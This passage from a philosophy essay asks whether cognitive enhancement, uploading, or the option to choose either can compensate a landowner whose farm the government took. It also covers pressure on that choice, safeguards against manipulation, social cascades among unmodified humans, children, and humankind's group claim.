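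This gives the officials a better rule than trusting what she says at the end. They could count a new preference only if she acquired it by learning something, and not if the treatment merely installed it. A preference produced by the injection would not count. Enhancement is harder to classify because it could change her preferences in both ways. The enhanced landowner might find wheat dull because she has discovered how much more there is to understand, which looks like learning. But she might instead find it dull because the engineers raised the level of stimulation her brain needs, which looks more like a side effect.

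### The case for her earlier values

The landowner is claiming for a loss she suffered when she had her earlier values, and what she lost mattered by those values. Goodin's objection to ends-displacing compensation applies even more strongly here, because the enhancement would change her ends rather than only direct her towards new ones. Davies describes a young radical who fears she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. He thinks she might have reason to resist the change, or at least to make it harder for her later self to get what it wants, although this would greatly frustrate her later self. Danaher similarly compares enhancement to a game against one's future self, who, like a future smoker, may not want what one wants now.

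Judging enhancement by a person's earlier values needn't rule it out. If the landowner has always been curious and restless, she may want the chance to become someone with new values, and she might score the enhanced life at 120 before she has it. Paul suggests that people can rationally choose a transformative experience because they want to discover what it is like. Davies notes that people differ in how much their sense of self depends on their relationships, and that some people don't much like who they are. The same treatment could therefore compensate the landowner's sister but not the landowner.

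This test can give a bad result because people have a limited ability to predict what will suit them. Suppose the landowner scores the enhanced life at 120 beforehand, but afterwards finds it unbearably lonely and scores it at 10, compared with 80 for the farm. If her earlier score settles the matter, the government has fully compensated her, even though she wishes every day that it hadn't. A person's earlier values can also be bad. Blackford suggests that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes that we now consider great improvements, such as the end of many sexual taboos and of many old excuses for war.

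### Requiring both, or taking an average

One response to these problems is to require that a payment pass by the person's values both before and after she receives it. The best argument for this is that neither the woman who lost the farm nor the woman who lives with the payment could then complain. The requirement rules out the contentment injection, which the earlier woman objects to, and the lonely enhancement, which the later woman objects to. A longer life with the same mind would pass, as would many moderate enhancements, such as a good memory or freedom from back pain.

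But under this rule, some people could never receive full compensation. Suppose losing the farm leaves the landowner severely depressed, she has come to see her misery as loyalty to the land, and the only effective treatment would make her stop caring about farming. Like Sharon, she would flourish afterwards. Even if she lived happily for forty years and kept telling the officials that they had fully compensated her, they would still owe her under this rule.

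The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers a more flexible approach in his work on choosing for changing selves. He proposes that a person weigh the values of her past, present and future selves and choose the option with the highest weighted average. Let w be the weight on the landowner's later values, with the rest on her earlier ones. Enhancement is then at least as good as the farm when

50(1 − w) + 500w ≥ 100(1 − w) + 20w

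which is true if w is at least 9.4%. This would let the government trade a modest loss by one set of values against a great gain by the other, as many people would want it to do for Sharon.

The calculation requires a common scale for two very different sets of values, and finding one is about as hard as finding a common scale for two people's happiness. An average also favours whichever self can reach higher scores. If a better enhancement raised the later score from 500 to 50,000, a weight of only 0.1% on the later values would be enough. The enhanced woman would then be a super-beneficiary within the landowner's own life, and the farmer's losses would hardly count. The landowner could reduce this problem by giving less weight to selves she had little psychological connection with, as McMahan's view suggests, but unless that weight was zero, a large enough score would still outweigh her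 objections.

It seems best to judge compensation first by the landowner's earlier values, including any openness to change, because they determine what she lost. Her later values can still help check whether she predicted correctly. This approach gives the wrong answer for people like Sharon, whose earlier values prevent their recovery. But the government can treat someone's depression because she needs help, without claiming that the treatment compensates her for her farm.

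The enhanced landowner might try to end the argument by telling the government that it owes her nothing. People do give up old claims after a change of heart. A man who becomes religious may drop a lawsuit that obsessed him the year before, and nobody says he needs his former self's permission. It would be different if the defendant had secretly given him a drug that converted him. A government that changes what the landowner wants is in much the same position, unless she agreed to the change while she still wanted the farm.

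## Whether leaving the choice to each person settles the matter

If the government can't tell whether enhancement or uploading would compensate the landowner, it could let her decide. Bostrom and Shulman seem to have something like this in mind. The lowest of their guarantees is access to a fantastically good life, "also including being given options of 'posthuman' paths of development". They don't say anyone should have to take those paths.

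If each person can choose, nobody would be replaced against her will. Parliament also wouldn't have to decide whether people survive uploading or which of a person's values should count. The landowner can refuse uploading if she thinks the upload would be somebody else, and her sister can accept it if she thinks the upload would be herself. Each of them acts on her own view of survival and of what makes a life good.

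This is a strong argument against forcing people to transform. But it doesn't show that everyone offered the choice has been compensated, because that depends on what people get if they refuse.

### Two packages

Suppose the government has taken a farm from each sister. As before, the landowner, judging by her present values, scores life on the farm at 100, life with neither the farm nor any payment at 60, and an enhanced life at 50. Her sister gives the same scores, except that she puts an enhanced life at 140.

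Under an unconditional package, the government gives every claimant enough land and money to bring an unmodified life back up to 100, with enhancement and uploading as extras. Under a conditional package, it pays a pension that brings an unmodified life up to only 70, and offers enhancement or uploading to anyone who wants more.

| Package | Landowner | Sister | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Refuses, 100 | Accepts, 140 | 120 |
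| Conditional | Refuses, 70 | Accepts, 140 | 105 |

The sisters make the same choices under both packages. The landowner, who refuses, is as well off as she was before the law passed if the package is unconditional, but 30 points worse off if it is conditional. Parliament could truthfully report that its claimants were better off on average than they had been on their farms, but her sister's gain does not compensate the landowner for her loss.

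Bostrom and Shulman's wording fits the unconditional package better, because it includes the posthuman options in a life that is supposed to be fantastically good even without them. But "access" is vague enough that a government could claim everyone has access to a wonderful life as long as a clinic will enhance anyone who asks.

Defenders of the conditional package could say that the landowner turned down full compensation, so she is responsible for the missing 30 points. Courts sometimes reduce damages for injured people who unreasonably refuse treatment. Similarly, Sparrow (2005) notes in *Defending Deaf Culture* that if a device could cure deafness, some people would call deafness an "elective disability" and conclude that society owed less support to those who stayed deaf.

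Leaving the choice to each person settles the matter only if refusing is unreasonable, as refusing a plaster cast may be. The landowner has good reasons to refuse both enhancement and uploading. By her own values, enhancement would leave her worse off than no payment at all, and about twice as many philosophers think uploading would kill her as think she would survive it.

Defenders could also say that nothing better is available. If no farmland is left, the government may be unable to bring an unmodified life back up to 100. The government should then offer enhancement, because it helps the sister and takes nothing from the landowner. But a debtor who can pay only 70% of what he owes still owes the rest, and lack of money wouldn't be an excuse for long in an enormously rich digital economy.

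### How free the choice would be

An unconditional package can become conditional without any change in the law. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* explains that when some people enhance themselves, others may have to do the same to stay as well off as they were. Voluntary enhancement can also weaken customs that restrain governments. A government that saw how much more enhanced workers produced might be tempted to make enhancement compulsory.

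A guaranteed human share would relieve some of this pressure, because people who live on a dividend don't have to compete for jobs. They would still compete with enhanced humans for partners, influence and seaside houses. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* argues that people who face a lifetime of exclusion from society and meaningful work have "almost no choice" about enhancing themselves. It adds that if the social causes of a need for enhancement are objectionable, the need is too. The landowner is in a worse position because the government offering her the remedy is the one that took her farm.

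People can feel strong pressure to accept an enhancement without any threat of force. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* describes soldiers who are officially free to decline one but fear that they will lose a promotion or that their comrades will think them disloyal. People seem to dislike the idea that anyone has a duty to enhance. In a survey of 80 British students reported in *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, only one agreed that people in highly responsible jobs, such as pilots and doctors, might have such a duty, and 44% completely disagreed.

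Bostrom and Shulman write that pressure could also come from governments, religious authorities, political movements, friends and family. They worry especially about pressure to become extremely loyal to a faction. If one party altered its members' minds to make them more loyal, its rivals might feel they had to do the same.

A choice can be free even when someone is pressed to make it. The landowner, for example, may accept treatment partly because her daughter begs her to live longer. Pressure matters most to compensation when the government that owes it also controls how much people lose by refusing. If parliament let the schools and clinics in the human territory decay, and people then rushed to the enhancement clinics, it couldn't fairly treat their choice as proof that they were satisfied.

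The landowner's choice would also be less free if minds far more capable than hers were persuading her. Bostrom and Shulman think powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade. Uploads would be even more vulnerable, because someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find its weaknesses. If officials got hold of a thousand copies of the landowner's upload, they could try a different sales pitch on each, then convince her with the most effective one. Her agreement to anything after uploading, such as a change in her values, could therefore be much weaker evidence of what she wanted than her agreement to upload.

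The first people to choose would know very little about what they were choosing because, as Blackford warned, they would have no enhanced people to learn from. Bostrom and Shulman describe someone who changes her motives without foreseeing a drawback, and whose new motives then make her unwilling to change back. People can consent to such risks, as explorers always have, but a government shouldn't make taking them the only way to receive compensation it owes.

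### Safeguards, and who gets a veto

Bostrom and Shulman suggest several safeguards, including stricter standards for informed consent, limits on some kinds of mental modification, and "guardian AIs" to protect people from manipulation. They only sketch these, but it isn't hard to see how they might work for the landowner.

She would first get a guardian AI to check every argument the officials' AI put to her. Someone other than parliament would have to choose the guardian. An independent examiner would then make sure she understood what she might lose by accepting and what she would still get if she refused.

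Next she could have a reversible trial, such as a month with a much better memory. Her old memory should return automatically at the end, so that she decides with her old mind whether to make the change permanent. But a month with a better memory would teach her little about what it's like to reason about a whole national library at once, and some changes may be impossible to undo, which would rule out a trial. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, particularly ones that could remove the will to reverse them.

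The most interesting safeguard is for digital minds. An earlier saved state of a mind could judge a change after seeing its effects. In the landowner's case, this might work as follows:

1. Engineers save a copy of her upload and leave it switched off.
2. They modify the running upload and let her live for a year.
3. They start the saved copy, show it how the year went, and let it question the modified woman.
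4. The copy approves the change or vetoes it.

This would let someone with the old values judge the actual result, much better than judging a forecast. But it can't safeguard the decision to upload, because no saved state exists until a person's brain has been scanned. A nondestructive scan could supply one beforehand, though a woman who doubts an upload would be her may not trust it to speak for her.

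Because small steps can add up to a large change, a copy started from the first saved state has to judge every stage. Its first verdict should be final, because officials could otherwise keep restarting the copy with different presentations until it said yes. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts would give them an 88% chance of at least one approval.

A harder question is whether an earlier state should have any authority over the later person. The saved copy still has the values that made losing the farm matter, and the landowner may have agreed to the change only because the copy could veto it. But after a year the modified woman has friendships and plans of her own, which reversing the change might destroy. Few adults would let a copy of themselves at fifteen cancel their present lives. The copy also has a conflict of interest if a veto lets it go on living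 and approval sends it back into storage.

It seems better to give the saved copy authority over the claim against the government than over the modified woman's life. Both could go on living whatever the copy decided. If the copy vetoed the change, it would keep the claim, and the modified woman would count as a new person with the ordinary rights of a digital mind. The government would have to support an extra mind, but it would not have to erase anyone to settle the claim.

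### What happens to those who refuse

Even a well-protected choice affects other people. Sparrow discusses the cochlear implant, which lets some deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve. Many Deaf people (the capital letter marks a cultural identity) see themselves as a minority with its own languages, schools and clubs, and some have compared the search for a cure to genocide. Sparrow imagines a future "bionic ear" that gives perfect hearing, and he thinks parents should decide whether their children get it. But about 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, and most of those parents would presumably choose the device. Deaf communities would then shrink until even Deaf parents thought their children would be better off hearing.

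The same could happen to unmodified humans. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, everyone scores their unmodified life at 100 as long as everyone else is unmodified too. Each 1% of the town that enhances itself lowers that score by 0.4 points for the rest, as friends drift away and schools close, so the last unmodified person would score their life at about 60. People's scores for an enhanced life are spread evenly from 60 to 110.

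At first only 200 of the 1,000 people want enhancement. Once they enhance, the value of an unmodified life drops to 92, so the 160 people who score an enhanced life between 92 and 100 enhance too. In each wave, a fifth of the remaining people enhance. About 107 people are still unmodified after ten waves, and eventually none are. Everyone has chosen freely, but by the values they started with, 800 people are worse off than before anybody enhanced.

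The result depends heavily on how much people need the company of other unmodified people. If the last unmodified person in town would still be at 80, because enhanced friends kept visiting and the government kept the schools open, about two-thirds of the town would stay unmodified. An unconditional package therefore has to guarantee more than an income. If the government pays for the enhancements that empty the town, it should also pay to keep the town a place where people would choose to live.

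### Who chooses for children

The option argument assumes that the person who transforms is the one who chooses, but someone else has to choose for young children. According to *Transcranial Electrical Stimulation to Enhance Cognitive Performance of Healthy Minors*, most authors agree that young children can't make decisions about enhancement, but opinions differ about teenagers.

Sparrow compares two views that would give parents very different amounts of freedom. On a liberal view, which he associates with the philosopher Will Kymlicka, a culture is valuable because it gives people self-respect and a range of lives to choose from, so a child should grow up wherever she will have the most opportunities. Sparrow points out that denying a deaf child a perfect bionic ear might then even count as child abuse. By the same reasoning, parents in a world full of posthumans could be doing wrong if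 they left their children unenhanced.

On a communitarian view, people need the standards of some culture to judge which opportunities are valuable. Deaf parents may reasonably think that their child would have more worthwhile opportunities in Deaf culture, and human parents could say the same about human life. Sparrow concludes that on this view parents should decide. That protects parents who refuse, but it also allows the great majority to accept, so it does nothing to stop the community from shrinking.

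Waiting would often be a good compromise, because a child who grows up unmodified can choose enhancement at eighteen, while an enhanced child may be unable to go back. But a child who waits would miss any enhancements that work only before birth or in early childhood, much as a first language has to be learned early. Partial enhancement could be worse than either full enhancement or none. Sparrow warns that children with today's imperfect cochlear implants can end up fluent in neither speech nor sign, and a slightly enhanced child might similarly fit in with neither humans nor posthumans.

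### Whether humankind can have a claim of its own

*Adapting Ourselves, Instead of the Environment* observes that small changes to individuals can add up to changes in a whole population. In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (2022), Rueda describes how genetic enhancement could create a new species if enhanced and unenhanced people became unable to have children together. Humans might then die out, either as a side effect of parents wanting healthier children or because people deliberately pursued posthumanity.

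Rueda formulates a principle that humanity has a duty to create posthumans with much better lives than ours, and argues that a strictly impartial utilitarian who accepted it might have to welcome human extinction. He rejects a full-scale programme to bring this about, partly because many people would be unwilling to join in. But that objection wouldn't apply if everyone eventually joined voluntarily. Blackford wouldn't necessarily object to that outcome, because he thinks that such a transformation is not the same as death, and that neither reason nor morality requires us to remain human.

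Suppose parliament subsidises enhancement, and as a result there are no unmodified humans in 200 years. It's hard to identify an individual who could complain, because the people who would have been born without the subsidy never exist, and the posthumans who live instead owe their existence to it.

In *Compensatory Justice* (Chapman 1991), a collection of essays, the political scientist James Fishkin discusses this problem. If a person can be harmed only by being made worse off than she would otherwise have been, nobody has a complaint here. If we compare only how well people live, regardless of who they are, the posthumans' better lives make the change an improvement. But by that standard, painlessly replacing all of Fishkin's readers with people who would enjoy his chapter more would also be an improvement.

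Fishkin tentatively suggests that a group might hold a claim to compensation even though its members change. He is writing about descendants of American slaves, who wouldn't exist if slavery had never happened. He requires a rule that directs the compensation mainly to the group's most disadvantaged members, and an account of who should pay. Governments are good candidates because they last longer than people. Another contributor, Ellen Frankel Paul, objected that no advocate of group compensation had set out criteria for which groups deserve it.

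Unmodified humans could meet Fishkin's conditions fairly easily. Parliament took the land and could still exist to pay compensation. The money should go mainly to people who lost a great deal and refused to transform. A human who accepts enhancement can give up only her own claim, just as a villager who moves away can sell her house but not the village school. If nine-tenths of humanity transformed, the rest would still be entitled to a territory and a say in how to run it. They might need more support per head than before, because a school for ten children costs far more per child than a school for a hundred.

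A group claim can't require people to stay, however. If the last unmodified human freely accepted an upload, nobody would be left to receive the support. Parliament might still have treated humans unfairly, since the town emptied even though most of its people would have preferred that nobody enhance. Parliament would have a much better defence if it had kept the half-empty schools and clinics open for decades and people had left anyway.
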